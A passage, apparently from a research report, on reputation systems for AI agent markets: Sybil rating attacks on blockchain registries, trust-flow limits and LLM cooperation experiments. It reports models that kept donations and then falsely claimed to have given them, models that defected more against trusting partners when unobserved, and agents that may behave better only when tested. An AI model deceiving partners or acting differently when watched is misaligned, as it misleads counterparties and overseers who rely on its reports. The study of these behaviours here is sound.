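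The registry's own summary function returns a plain average, and the contract accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸. One reviewer can therefore set an agent's average to almost anything. To move n ratings with an average of m to a target T, the reviewer submits

(n + 1)T − nm.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. However, buyers were not meant to rely on an unfiltered average. The function requires the caller to choose which reviewers to include, and the standard leaves more careful scoring to outside services.

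Limiting ratings to a range from 0 to 100 prevents one extreme number from deciding the result, but an attacker can still submit many top marks. To raise the average from m to T, it needs

n(T − m) / (100 − T)

of them, rounded up. A provider with 20 ratings averaging 80 needs 20 top marks to reach 90, which would cost about five cents on Base. Most agents have far fewer ratings. Xiong and colleagues calculated that one top mark was enough to lift the median agent to 90 on each chain, and that between 68 and 88 percent of agents needed no more than five.

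They recommend using the median, or an average that leaves out the highest and lowest ratings. An attacker then needs about as many fake ratings as there are honest ones to control the result. This is still affordable where ratings are cheap: at Base's median cost, an attacker could outvote 1,552 honest ratings with about 1,553 fake ones for roughly $4.20.

A median rating also hides rare but serious misconduct. If a data-cleaning provider does 95 jobs well and steals from five customers, its median rating may still be perfect. A marketplace should therefore show proven fraud separately from satisfaction ratings.

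Limiting each reviewer's influence also helps. One account on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Counting only its latest rating, or its average, would give it the same weight as any other customer. Xiong and colleagues suggest also limiting the combined influence of all accounts that appear to share a funder. An attacker with 1,000 accounts would then have no more influence than one customer, as long as the marketplace could recognise that the accounts were linked.

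### Finding fake reviewers, and mistaking real ones for fakes

On these blockchains, a new account needs currency to pay the fee before it can submit feedback, and the blockchain permanently records who first funded it. Xiong and colleagues used these records to look for Sybils, tracing each reviewer to its first funder, then to that funder's own first funder, and so on. They grouped reviewers that led back to the same starting account and flagged them as Sybils. They also linked groups on different chains if the same address had funded them.

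This method can flag innocent people. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay withdrawals from a few large accounts, so two strangers who bought currency from the same exchange could appear to be one party. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, but an exchange's payout account may be an ordinary one. An app that pays its users' first fees could cause the same error, as could a company that gives each department its own account.

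The payment data show that a flag can be hard to interpret. On Base, 770 feedback records claimed proof of payment, and 713 of these came from flagged reviewers. At least 669 of the 770 referred to real payments, so at least 612 of the records from flagged reviewers did too. It is impossible to tell from the funding history alone whether the providers were paying themselves or the method had flagged genuine customers.

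The method can also miss Sybils if an operator withdraws from several exchanges or funds its accounts through a smart contract. Xiong and colleagues found 80 reviewers on Base that one operator had funded through a contract and that behaved almost identically. A rule that ignores contracts would not have grouped them. The researchers found them by looking up who had triggered the funding transactions.

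The flagged shares are therefore better read as estimates of suspicious reviewing than as counts of proven fakes. When the researchers removed the flagged records, 24,822 agents on Base, 87 percent of those with ratings, lost all their feedback, but some of these agents may have had real customers. Even without the flags, buyers should not trust the scores, because nearly all the feedback lacks evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent, and one cheap rating can change most scores.

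On Ethereum, among agents that kept some feedback after the removal, the flagged feedback had raised the median agent's score by 11 points, and by about 16 points for those with a valid file and a declared service. This fits an effort to promote agents that customers might hire. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged feedback had lowered the median score by about 9 points. This could have happened without a smear campaign, because the largest group of reviewers there gave a score of 70 in 73 percent of its ratings, which would pull down any agent with better marks. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether anybody lost money by relying on a manipulated score.

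### Why a score needs a trusted starting point

ERC-8004 predicts that outside services will give reviewers reputations of their own, so that buyers can ignore the unreliable ones. But Sybils can vouch for one another as reviewers just as they can as providers. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that a large class of scoring methods cannot avoid this problem.

In a network where each link records how one member rates another, a reputation function uses the links to give every member a score. The function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, so that two members in identical positions get the same score. It is Sybilproof if nobody can improve their standing by creating extra identities. The theorem is that no symmetric function can be Sybilproof, apart from trivial ones that give everyone the same score.

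An attacker can get a top score from a symmetric reputation function by copying the whole network. Suppose a market has 1,000 members and Alice's agent has the highest score. An attacker creates 1,000 Sybils and has them rate one another in the same pattern as the real members. One of the Sybils then has the same position in the copy as Alice's agent has in the original. A symmetric function must give both the same score, so the attacker owns an account with the joint highest score, although no real customer has ever rated it.

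Reproducing all 122,798 feedback records in Base's registry would cost only about $330 in fees at the median cost per record, not counting the cost of registering the agents and funding the accounts.

The theorem does not apply to scores measured from a trusted starting point, because they are not symmetric. Suppose a buyer starts with a few accounts it already trusts and scores other members by how much trust reaches them from those accounts. The attacker can copy the trusted accounts too, but the buyer's software does not start from the copies, so the copied network gains trust only if a real member extends some to it.

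A trusted starting point is not enough by itself. If a score counts the routes from the trusted account to a provider, an attacker that has earned one link can place ten Sybils between that link and another of its accounts, creating ten routes to that account. A safer method gives every link a limit and calculates how much trust could flow to the provider without exceeding any limit. Ten routes that all pass through one link with a limit of 10 can carry only 10 in total.

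Cheng and Friedman showed that certain asymmetric functions are Sybilproof. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021), which notes this result, proposes stricter requirements for preventing the Sybil attacks that bring the largest gains.

A drawback of such scores for users is that there is no single score to display, because a provider can be trustworthy from one buyer's starting point and unknown from another's.

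### How much money a score may unlock

Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of faking a score with the payments agents received. Among Base agents with payments the researchers could attribute to them, the median agent had received $0.70, about 259 times the median cost of submitting one rating. Past payments are only a rough guide to how much a thief could take, but faking a score costs so little that even a small theft would cover it.

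Clients should trust a provider with less money because of its good record than the record would cost to fake. In the example with a 2 percent marketplace fee, 50 fake sales cost a provider 60, so all its clients together should trust it with no more than 60 at once because of that record. A separate limit of 60 for each client would let the provider cheat ten clients and collect 600.

This rule is hard on honest providers. After 50 good jobs, a data-cleaning provider could hold only one prepaid order at a time, although its future business is worth 100 and would deter it from stealing somewhat more than the payment for one order. A marketplace could raise the limit if it had better evidence that the 50 customers were real and independent. A trust network is one way to use such evidence.

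AgentValve turns trust between agents into spending limits. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, A and C are honest agents, and B is an attacker with four Sybils. Only two links lead from the honest side to B's side, and each has a limit of 10. B can set the limits among its own Sybils to 1,000 or add thousands more. But every payment from an honest buyer to B's side has to cross one of the two links, so honest buyers together can have at most 20 at risk at any moment.

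Suppose one buyer pays 10 across the first link and another pays 6 across the second. The contract reserves these amounts, leaving 4. If a third buyer then tries to pay 5 to a different Sybil, the contract refuses the payment. What happens next depends on the buyers' feedback:

- The first buyer complains, and its link permanently loses 10.
- The second buyer is satisfied, so the 6 becomes available again and the contract adds a new direct link of 6 from this buyer to the Sybil it paid.
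- If a buyer gives no feedback before the deadline, the reserved amount becomes available again without any new link.

After the complaint and the good review, the total limit on the links into B's side is 16. If both buyers had complained, it would be 4.

The limit caps losses at any one moment, but not total losses over time. If buyers can't tell that the work is bad and let the deadline pass, B can take 20 in every round, or 200 over ten rounds. If they mistakenly praise the work, the limit grows. AgentValve therefore works best where bad work becomes obvious quickly.

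A dishonest buyer can also attack the network by complaining about good work, which destroys trust along the payment's route. To attack through honest agents, it first needs a link to one of them, which it gets by paying that agent and leaving positive feedback. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if routes can have up to ten links, the attacker can destroy at most nine units of trust between honest agents for every unit it has paid them. A lower limit on route length reduces the damage but makes it harder for buyers to reach providers.

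### Tests of AgentValve

Zhang and colleagues tested the limit by adding up to 10,000 Sybils to a network built from real Ethereum payments and to artificial networks. The amount at risk stayed at the limit however many Sybils they added. Under two comparison policies, which let each account receive more money as its positive feedback grew, 10,000 Sybils raised the amount at risk 10,000-fold. This increase follows from how they set up the comparison, so the test mainly confirms that the software enforces the limit they had proved.

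Payments across a single link cost between $0.04 and $0.21 in Ethereum fees, about three times as much as a plain transfer. A route with eight links would cost roughly $0.11 to $0.56 at the same prices, and buyers pay a further fee to give feedback. These fees are reasonable for a job worth $60 but not for a ten-cent data call. Using a cheaper blockchain or checking many small purchases together would help.

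A more serious difficulty is that today's networks have too few links. The network built from Ethereum payments had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, and only 1.8 percent of ordered pairs of owners had any route between them. The researchers tried 100 payments between owners that did have a route, and only half went through, even with up to ten links per route and eight routes per payment. For 44 of the payments, the links did not have enough capacity whatever route the payment took.

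These results may be optimistic, because the researchers treated every past payment as though it had satisfied the buyer. The network was also fragile. Removing its most important link disconnected about 12 percent of the pairs that had been able to reach each other.

Results were much better on an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, where nearly every payment went through when it could use two routes of up to ten links. AgentValve could therefore work well in a busy market with many overlapping relationships, but it would be hard to use it to start such a market from nothing.

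New providers buy their first links from trusted starting accounts, which Zhang and colleagues call TrustRoots. These accounts also let a new buyer make its first payment before it has any links. The proofs assume that every TrustRoot is honest. A dishonest TrustRoot with links to its associates could expose new buyers to losses that the guaranteed limit does not include.

Somebody therefore has to choose the TrustRoots, protect their keys and decide how much trust they may extend. This brings back a weaker form of the central authority that Douceur found necessary. A TrustRoot does not have to work out whether two newcomers are the same person, because every name requires its own fee. But the TrustRoots' budgets also limit how many honest newcomers can enter, so whoever controls the TrustRoots has power over the market.

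### Signs that a record is being gamed

A marketplace that can't verify every transaction can still look for patterns that independent customers would rarely produce, though each of these patterns can also have an innocent explanation. Most of the examples below come from Xiong and colleagues' study.

| Sign | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A few reviewers keep rating the same agents | Nine linked reviewers on Ethereum left 90 ratings on three agents | Regular customers rate every job |
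| Many accounts follow the same script | 80 accounts on Base each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 then made no more transactions | An app creates a temporary account for each user |
| The same score keeps recurring | A group on BNB Smart Chain gave a score of 70 in 73 percent of 21,863 ratings | An automatic monitor applies a fixed test |
| Ratings arrive in a burst | The same group left 6,295 ratings within 24 hours | A service uploads its results in batches |
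| Independent records disagree | Agents that scored 90 to 100 on BNB Smart Chain scored anywhere from 40 to 100 on Base | Reviewers on the two chains measured different things |

Two measures help to distinguish the main patterns. The first is the number of different agents a group rated, divided by its total number of ratings. The second is the share of ratings in which a reviewer rated the same agent again. The nine Ethereum reviewers gave 90 ratings to three agents, so their first figure is 3/90, or about 3 percent. Only 27 different pairings of reviewer and agent were possible, so at least 63 of the ratings, or 70 percent, were repeats. These figures suggest an effort to raise a few chosen scores. A group that rates many agents once each scores high on the first measure and low on the second, which suggests mass production of ratings.

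Honest monitoring services can also produce reviews that look mass-produced. ERC-8004 lets reviewers report whether an agent is reachable or how quickly it responds, and a service that checks thousands of agents will repeat the same labels and scores. But it has no obvious need to spread its reports across 80 short-lived accounts. A marketplace could ask such services to use one declared account and keep their measurements separate from customer ratings.

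A marketplace can also test an agent's score by recalculating it without the largest group of linked reviewers. If the score barely changes, it matters little whether the group is fake. If the score falls sharply or disappears, the marketplace should look for evidence of real work before letting clients entrust the agent with more money.

Attackers can adapt to any published test by varying their scores, spacing out their ratings and funding accounts from different sources. This raises their costs but also makes the remaining fakes harder to find. The marketplace should therefore match its response to the strength of the evidence. A suspicious pattern justifies lowering the amount of money that a score unlocks, which does limited harm if the suspicion is wrong. The marketplace should have proof of fraud before it takes a provider's stake or excludes the provider's owner, especially since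 a competitor can buy obviously fake praise for a provider to get it punished.

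## Testing whether AI agents respond to reputation

An accurate record deters cheating only if buyers' agents act on it and the provider's agent or its owner expects them to. An owner can respond by supervising the agent or replacing its model, but that takes time. The agent itself could respond faster, by behaving better during a transaction because later buyers will see its record. Experiments with language models test whether agents do this.

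### Reputation compared with other remedies

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reputation with three other remedies, using the same models and the same four social dilemmas:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2.
- In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put 1 into a pot, which grows by half before all three share it equally.
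- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They were told to maximise their own points. In repeated play, each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another.

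Under repetition, the same players kept meeting. Under reputation, each player met randomly chosen partners every round and saw a record of those partners' past behaviour. A simple record showed what a partner had done in its last three rounds. An extended record also showed what that partner's former partners had done in their own earlier rounds, and so on. The table gives average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

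| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

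The simple record closed about a quarter of the gap between no mechanism and full cooperation, and the extended record closed about a sixth. Much of this improvement came from the trust game, and reputation made no clear difference in the traveller's dilemma. The experiment covered more than 50,000 decisions but ran each combination only three times, so the averages are more reliable than any single comparison.

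The ranking also depends on the kind of game. Tewolde and colleagues ran a fifth game, the stag hunt, in which a player does best by cooperating if its partner does too. Reputation came first there, with an average payoff of 4.96 out of 5 using the simple record, compared with 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 without any mechanism. Reputation therefore seems to help these models most when they need reassurance about a partner and have nothing to gain by cheating, which is not the situation in the data-cleaning market.

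### Why the models did not follow the incentives

The incentives to cooperate were strong enough to outweigh the gain from defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects against a cooperator gains 1 immediately. If the defection stays on its record for three rounds and deprives it of a cooperative partner each time, it loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95.

The proof that reputation can sustain cooperation uses a rule similar to Friedman and Resnick's. Players cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest, and a player loses its good standing only by defecting without justification. To tell whether a partner's past defection was justified, a player has to know whether the player that partner defected against was in good standing at the time. The extended record is meant to provide this information.

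In theory, the extended record should therefore work better, but the proof requires an unlimited history and the experiment showed the models only three rounds. For the records the models saw, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that players would not want to carry out.

Tewolde suggests that the additional information became clutter. A contract makes the new incentives explicit, but with a history the agent has to work out what the other player is likely to do and how to respond. In the reputation games, the models' written reasoning expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies in 58 percent of decisions, far more often than under any other mechanism.

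But the evidence that more information does harm is fairly weak. About two-thirds of the gap between the two records comes from the trust game. When the researchers varied the settings in the prisoner's dilemma, the extended record did slightly better in two of the five versions. With a history of two rounds, for example, it scored 0.54, compared with 0.49 for the simple record.

The models responded the wrong way when another round became more likely, which is a clearer warning sign. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simple record, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 percent. It should have risen, because a good record should be more valuable when the game is likely to last longer.

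The models punished bad records, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. If buyers' agents did the same in a market where new names were free, a provider that cheated would gain by returning under a new name, and an honest provider would gain nothing from its record. However, partners without a history appeared only in the first round, so the models may just have become less cooperative over time, whatever the records showed.

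### What happens when successful agents spread

Users are likely to switch to agents that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this, starting with a population split equally among the six models. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earned more against the current population increased their share.

Without a mechanism, selection removed the little cooperation there was. GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, lost out to the others, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repetition, the score rose from 0.587 to 0.992. It reached 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts. Models that exploited others did well at first in some games but lost their advantage as the models they exploited became rarer.

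There are no corresponding figures for reputation, because the calculation needs a table of what each model earns against each possible combination of opponents. Tewolde and colleagues could not sensibly build such a table for reputation, where partners change every round and a player's treatment depends on what it did to others. One way to get these figures would be to rerun the whole market with many different mixes of models.

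Reputation might not improve as much as repetition did. Qwen earned the most under both forms of reputation but came second from last under mediation, so a model's success with one mechanism is a poor guide to its success with another. Selection could also favour models that exploit trusting partners if too few others read the records.

### Mediation and contracts as alternatives

Mediation lets agents delegate their decision to a third party whose rules everyone can see. In the experiment, each agent proposed a mediator, the agents voted, and each then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator. A well-designed mediator cooperates for all the agents if they all delegate, and otherwise defects for those that did. An agent then gains nothing by refusing to delegate, because the others won't cooperate with it.

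A contract changes the payoffs directly. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and its victim gets 0. Suppose both players agree that a lone defector must transfer 2 to its victim. Each player then gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does, so neither needs to predict the other's behaviour.

One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. But the weaker models were less reliable, and GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. Contracts can also divide the gains unevenly. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude earned 0.85 on average, less than the 1 it would have earned had everyone defected, while Qwen earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. The margins of error are wide, but an agent that negotiates generously could end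 up worse off by giving others too much in return for cooperating.

In the data-cleaning market, the equivalent contract would make a provider pay back more than 50 whenever its work is bad. This is close to the stakes and escrow discussed earlier, and it needs somebody who can judge the work and move the money. In *CoopEval*, software observed every action and enforced every payment perfectly. Reputation also needs somebody to judge the work, but nobody has to control the provider's money, so it is still useful where a contract can't be enforced or would cost more to enforce than the job is worth.

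### Letting agents talk about one another

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains from reputation. Its system, ALIGN, lets agents publish messages about how others have behaved. In the main test, nine agents played a donation game in which a donor could pay 1 to give a recipient 5. No two agents met twice. After each encounter, the recipient wrote a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and later donors could read it.

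The researchers tested eight models: GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi K2, Qwen3-235B, and DeepSeek-V3.1 with and without reasoning. They told the agents that play would continue indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.99, and ran each test five times. In two separate variations, they replaced the messages with simple ratings and let donors publish their own accounts of their actions. The table shows cooperation rates averaged across the eight models.

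| What later partners could see | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| A rating of 0 or 1 with no agreed meaning | 43% |
| A rating of 0 or 1, where 1 means approval | 77% |
| Written messages from recipients | 86% |
| Written messages from recipients and donors | 58% |

Telling the agents what the ratings meant raised cooperation by 34 percentage points. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 20 to 99 percent. When the ratings had no agreed meaning, o4-mini wrote that a rating nobody knew how to interpret could not bring it any future benefit. A marketplace should therefore state clearly what each mark on a record means and how others are expected to respond to it.

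Letting donors describe their own conduct cut Llama's cooperation from 94 to 15 percent, Kimi's from 73 to 22 percent and Qwen's from 69 percent to zero, though Zhu and colleagues stress that most models still cooperated. Some donors kept their money and then claimed to have given it. In one example, Qwen's reasoning was that the recipient's contradictory report would leave later agents unsure whom to believe. Reputation systems should at least keep providers' claims about their own work separate from customers' reviews.

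Several models responded to incentives much as the theory predicts. Under Nowak and Sigmund's condition, a donor that gives up 1 so that the recipient gains 5 should cooperate only if the discount factor is at least 1/5, the ratio of the donor's loss to the recipient's gain. DeepSeek with reasoning never cooperated at a discount factor of 0.1, cooperated 80 percent of the time at 0.5, and always cooperated at 0.99. When agents knew that the game would end after 36 rounds, the four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models almost never cooperated, even though recipients could still publish messages.

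GPT-4o mini, by contrast, cooperated at least 96 percent of the time in all these conditions, so its cooperation did not depend on the threat of a bad reputation.

The researchers also tried a market closer to the data-cleaning example. Six sellers chose between high and low quality, and six buyers chose between an expensive customised product, a cheap standard one and no purchase. A seller earned the most by selling a low-quality customised product. With DeepSeek's reasoning model, public reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11 to 99 percent, and the share of buyers choosing customised products from 8 to 95 percent.

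With Kimi, reviews raised high-quality production from 26 to 99 percent, but only 38 percent of purchases were customised. Sellers' average earnings fell from 1.05 to 0.76 per round because they paid for quality that buyers did not reward. Such a market might not last, since honest providers need the price premium that Klein and Leffler describe. Tests of a reputation system should therefore check how buyers respond as well as how sellers behave.

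### How reliable the judges are

Agents in ALIGN sometimes gave false reports without being told to. Gemini praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had given nothing, and Qwen publicly condemned a donor that had helped it. Agents kept cooperating in the main tests despite these errors, partly because they could compare the reports with their own experience.

Zhu and colleagues then added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers. Two attackers in a small population are a mild threat compared with the thousands of Sybil identities a real market might face, so this test provides little evidence about whether reputation systems can resist mass-produced reviews.

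Language models may also be too lenient. In ALIGN, chat models mostly commented neutrally on defections, while reasoning models mostly criticised them. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) concludes that current language models tend to judge reputation too forgivingly and can be unreliable at preventing exploitation in the long run. A marketplace that uses a model to summarise complaints should check that serious misconduct still stands out in the summary.

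### Why the results differ

The closest comparison between the two studies is on the prisoner's dilemma, which both used. The figures below for both studies are averages across models.

| | *CoopEval* | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| What the record contained | Actions from the last three rounds | Written messages about all earlier rounds |
| Cost of cooperating, and benefit to the partner | 1 and 2 | 1 and 5 |
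| Weight of the next round | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Who played | Six models playing one another | Agents built on the same model |
| Cooperation without a record | 10% | 12% |
| Cooperation with a record | 36% or 41% | 65% |

The gap here is smaller than in the headline results. ALIGN's 86 percent comes from the donation game, and *CoopEval*'s low average includes the traveller's dilemma, where reputation had no effect. The baselines are close, so they explain little of the difference.

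Agents had more to gain from cooperating in ALIGN, because giving up the same amount brought the recipient a much larger benefit and future payoffs carried more weight. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 in ALIGN's donation game reduced average cooperation from 86 to 66 percent. Part of the gap may therefore be due to the payoffs rather than how the agents shared information.

Reputation probably also works better when agents interpret the record in the same way. Tewolde acknowledges that *CoopEval* gave agents histories without any way to agree on a norm for judging them. ALIGN's messages combined a report with a judgement, such as a warning not to trust a particular donor. ALIGN's test with agreed ratings is good evidence that a shared interpretation helps, since only the meaning of the ratings changed.

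Differences in the prompts seem less important. Both studies told agents that future partners would learn about their actions and might respond. ALIGN's main prompts also explained how to reason about equilibria, but removing this explanation lowered average cooperation in the donation game only from 86 to 83 percent. The effect of mixing different models is harder to judge, because neither study isolated it. Agents built on the same model may interpret one another's messages more easily, an advantage they would lose in an open market.

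Some experiments also begin with more cooperative agents. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes RepuNet, in which each agent tracks how others see it and how it sees each of them. Agents update these views through encounters and gossip, and use them to decide whether to keep or cut their connections. They can therefore avoid a cheat altogether, whereas players in *CoopEval* had to play whichever partner they drew. But Zhu and colleagues point out that the RepuNet study seeded its population with altruistic agents. Cooperation in such a group does not show that reputation would persuade self-interested agents to behave well.

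### Telling a model that its choice is on the record

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the agent's own record, because the agents also gained information about their partners. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, separated the two effects. They gave five small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) a series of one-round prisoner's dilemmas. In the prompt, they told the model in half of the trials that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half that the choice was anonymous and would leave no record.

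The three reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when they believed their choice was public. For the two ordinary instruction-tuned models, the difference was 3.9 points. With about 500 trials in each condition, chance alone could produce a difference of up to six points, so the smaller effect may not be real.

The partner's record had a much larger effect. Reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. These models were better at using other agents' reputations than at protecting their own, which would make reputation more useful for informing buyers than for deterring providers.

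When the reasoning models' choices were private, they sometimes defected more against partners with the highest possible score than against those one point lower. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to exploit especially trustworthy partners when nobody is watching. The difference was small, but it is a reason to include trusting customers in any test.

Jung and colleagues also reminded models that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total score. In repeated games with the same partner, the reminder increased the difference between how often the reasoning model Qwen3-8B cooperated with generous opponents and with exploitative ones, from 53 to 80 points. The instruction-tuned model did not improve. The researchers describe this as a reminder that current actions affect future reputations, but the text did not mention reputation, and they did not use it in the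 public and private trials. It may be worth trying in a prompt, but its effect on how models respond to reputation is unknown.

### How much games can reveal about deployed agents

All these experiments use textbook games, so their results may not carry over to deployed agents. In the games, the prompt lists every payoff, the agent chooses between a few labelled actions, and its only goal is to score points. A deployed agent has to notice that it could cheat, and it may also have to serve a customer, follow company policy or stay within a budget. The models' training data also includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, so they may be repeating a known answer.

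Models may cooperate in these tests partly because of what they learned in training. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect this may be because the game is simple or appears often in training data. Zhu and colleagues accept that cooperation in ALIGN may depend partly on what models have learned from human writing about gossip, punishment and politeness.

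*CoopEval* left out the names of the games and gave the actions neutral labels, although a model could still recognise the payoffs. ALIGN's market and investment game had more realistic roles, and some models behaved very differently across its settings. Kimi, for instance, cooperated 73 percent of the time in the donation game but invested nothing in the investment game, with or without public messages. A high score in one game is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in another, and weaker evidence of how a deployed agent will behave.

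Changes in cooperation between conditions are more informative than the cooperation rates. A model that defects in nearly every one-shot game when told to maximise its points will not necessarily cheat nearly every customer. But if its cooperation does not change when a record becomes available, even though the prompt states every payoff, there is little reason to expect it to respond to an unstated threat in the middle of a complicated job. Games are more useful for identifying agents that ignore reputation than for confirming that an agent respects it.

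The models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. The experiments also leave out the agent's owner, who may respond to ratings even if the agent does not. Tewolde plans to test mechanisms in agent markets and against deceptive opponents, which would address part of the objection. An operator can get more relevant evidence sooner by testing its own agents on the kind of work they do.

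### A test to run before relying on reputation

Suppose the data-cleaning marketplace wants to know whether public ratings will keep providers' agents honest. It could run the following test.

1. Prepare realistic jobs with planted errors, so that the tester can tell whether the agent did the work. Give the agent an easy way to cheat, such as returning the file unchanged with a report that it is clean. Do not mention games or list payoffs.
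2. Choose at random whether the terms of each job say that a public review will follow or that the job will leave no record. Keep everything else the same and compare how often the agent cheats.
3. Vary what the agent can gain. Some jobs should offer only the usual payment of 60, and others should include access to a dummy account holding 500. By the earlier calculation, reputation should deter only the smaller theft.
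4. Tell the agent on some jobs that its account will close afterwards. If it cheats only on these, it is treating reputation as a reason to behave but cannot be trusted with a last job.
5. Show buyers' agents identical offers from providers with a good record, a bad record and no record, swapping the records between offers. Buyers should prefer the good record to no record, as well as avoiding the bad one.
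6. Add scripted opponents, including an agent that always cheats, a pair that praise each other falsely, and a customer that trusts everyone.

The marketplace could model its scripted opponents on those in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), which presents COOPER, a method in which agents learn by trial and error instead of following a prompt. To test whether a COOPER agent can adapt to unfamiliar norms, the researchers place it among agents with fixed rules. One type cooperates unless its partner's reputation is very low. Another defects unless its partner's reputation is high enough. A third starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last action, but defects if the partner's reputation falls too far. An agent that understands how its reputation affects the way others treat it should adapt its behaviour to the rule it faces.

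The test needs many more runs than most of these experiments used. If agents cheat on 10 percent of unrecorded jobs and ratings halve that rate, the marketplace needs about 430 jobs in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference as small as the 3.9 points in *SODE* would take about 2,600 jobs per condition if agents cheated around half the time.

After 300 jobs without any cheating, the true rate of cheating could still be as high as 1 percent. If each job gave access to 500, the expected loss at that rate would be 5 per job, half of an honest provider's profit. The marketplace should base its spending limits on the 1 percent upper estimate rather than the observed rate of zero.

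An agent that is honest whether or not a job affects its ratings may be good to deal with, but its honesty does not depend on the ratings. The marketplace would then have to repeat the test whenever the agent's model or prompt changes. It should also check a random sample of live jobs, in case agents recognise the test and behave better during it.

If agents cheat just as often on recorded jobs as on unrecorded ones, the marketplace can still use ratings to help buyers choose and to pressure the agents' owners. It should use escrow and tight limits on what the agent can access for protection during a job.

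## Refusing to deal with anonymous agents, and where voluntary refusal fails

A bad record hurts a provider only if buyers turn the provider away because of it. Buyers also have to turn away anonymous agents, which are agents with no persistent identity. Otherwise a provider that cheats can drop its name and keep selling. But refusing an offer may mean giving up a profitable deal, so a buyer needs a reason to refuse.

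Suppose a data-cleaning job is worth 70 to a buyer that pays 60 in advance. The buyer gains 10 if the provider does the work and loses 60 if it doesn't, so the buyer breaks even when the chance of good work is 60/70, or about 86 percent. A buyer that thinks an anonymous provider is less reliable than this will refuse out of self-interest alone. If an identified provider with a good record also charges 60, even a small doubt about the anonymous one is enough reason to refuse it.

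This reason no longer applies when the buyer can protect itself. If a known cheat accepts payment through escrow, the buyer gains 10 from a good job and doesn't pay for a bad one, whatever the provider did in the past. Refusing would mean giving up the 10, and the benefit would go to other buyers, because the threat of refusal deters cheating. Two models of medieval trade explain how a merchant might still gain by refusing.

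### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from the western part of the Muslim world who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Cairo could save himself a voyage by having an agent in Sicily sell his goods, but the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. The economic historian Avner Greif argued that the Maghribis prevented this by sharing news about agents and refusing to hire anyone who had cheated one of them.

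Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants*, sets out Greif's explanation of why merchants would join such a boycott. A merchant keeps an agent honest by paying a wage that makes keeping the job worth more than stealing the goods. When a job ends for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct, an honest agent finds other work but a known cheat does not. The cheat therefore has less to gain from good behaviour, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest.

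If agents earn nothing while out of work, the lowest wage that keeps an agent honest is

A × [1 − δ(1 − s) − δsH].

A is what the agent could steal, δ is the discount factor, and s is the chance each period that the job ends by accident. H measures how easily the agent would find another job, from 0 if nobody will hire him to 1 if he finds one immediately. Suppose an agent can steal 60, the discount factor is 0.9, and one job in five ends by accident each period. An honest agent with a 50 percent chance of finding work in any period has an H of about 0.91 and needs a wage of about 7 to stay honest. A known cheat has an H of 0 and needs 16.8. Each merchant therefore avoids the cheat to save money, even if he doesn't care about the other merchants.

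If jobs never ended by accident, both agents would need a wage of 6, and merchants would have no reason to prefer the honest one.

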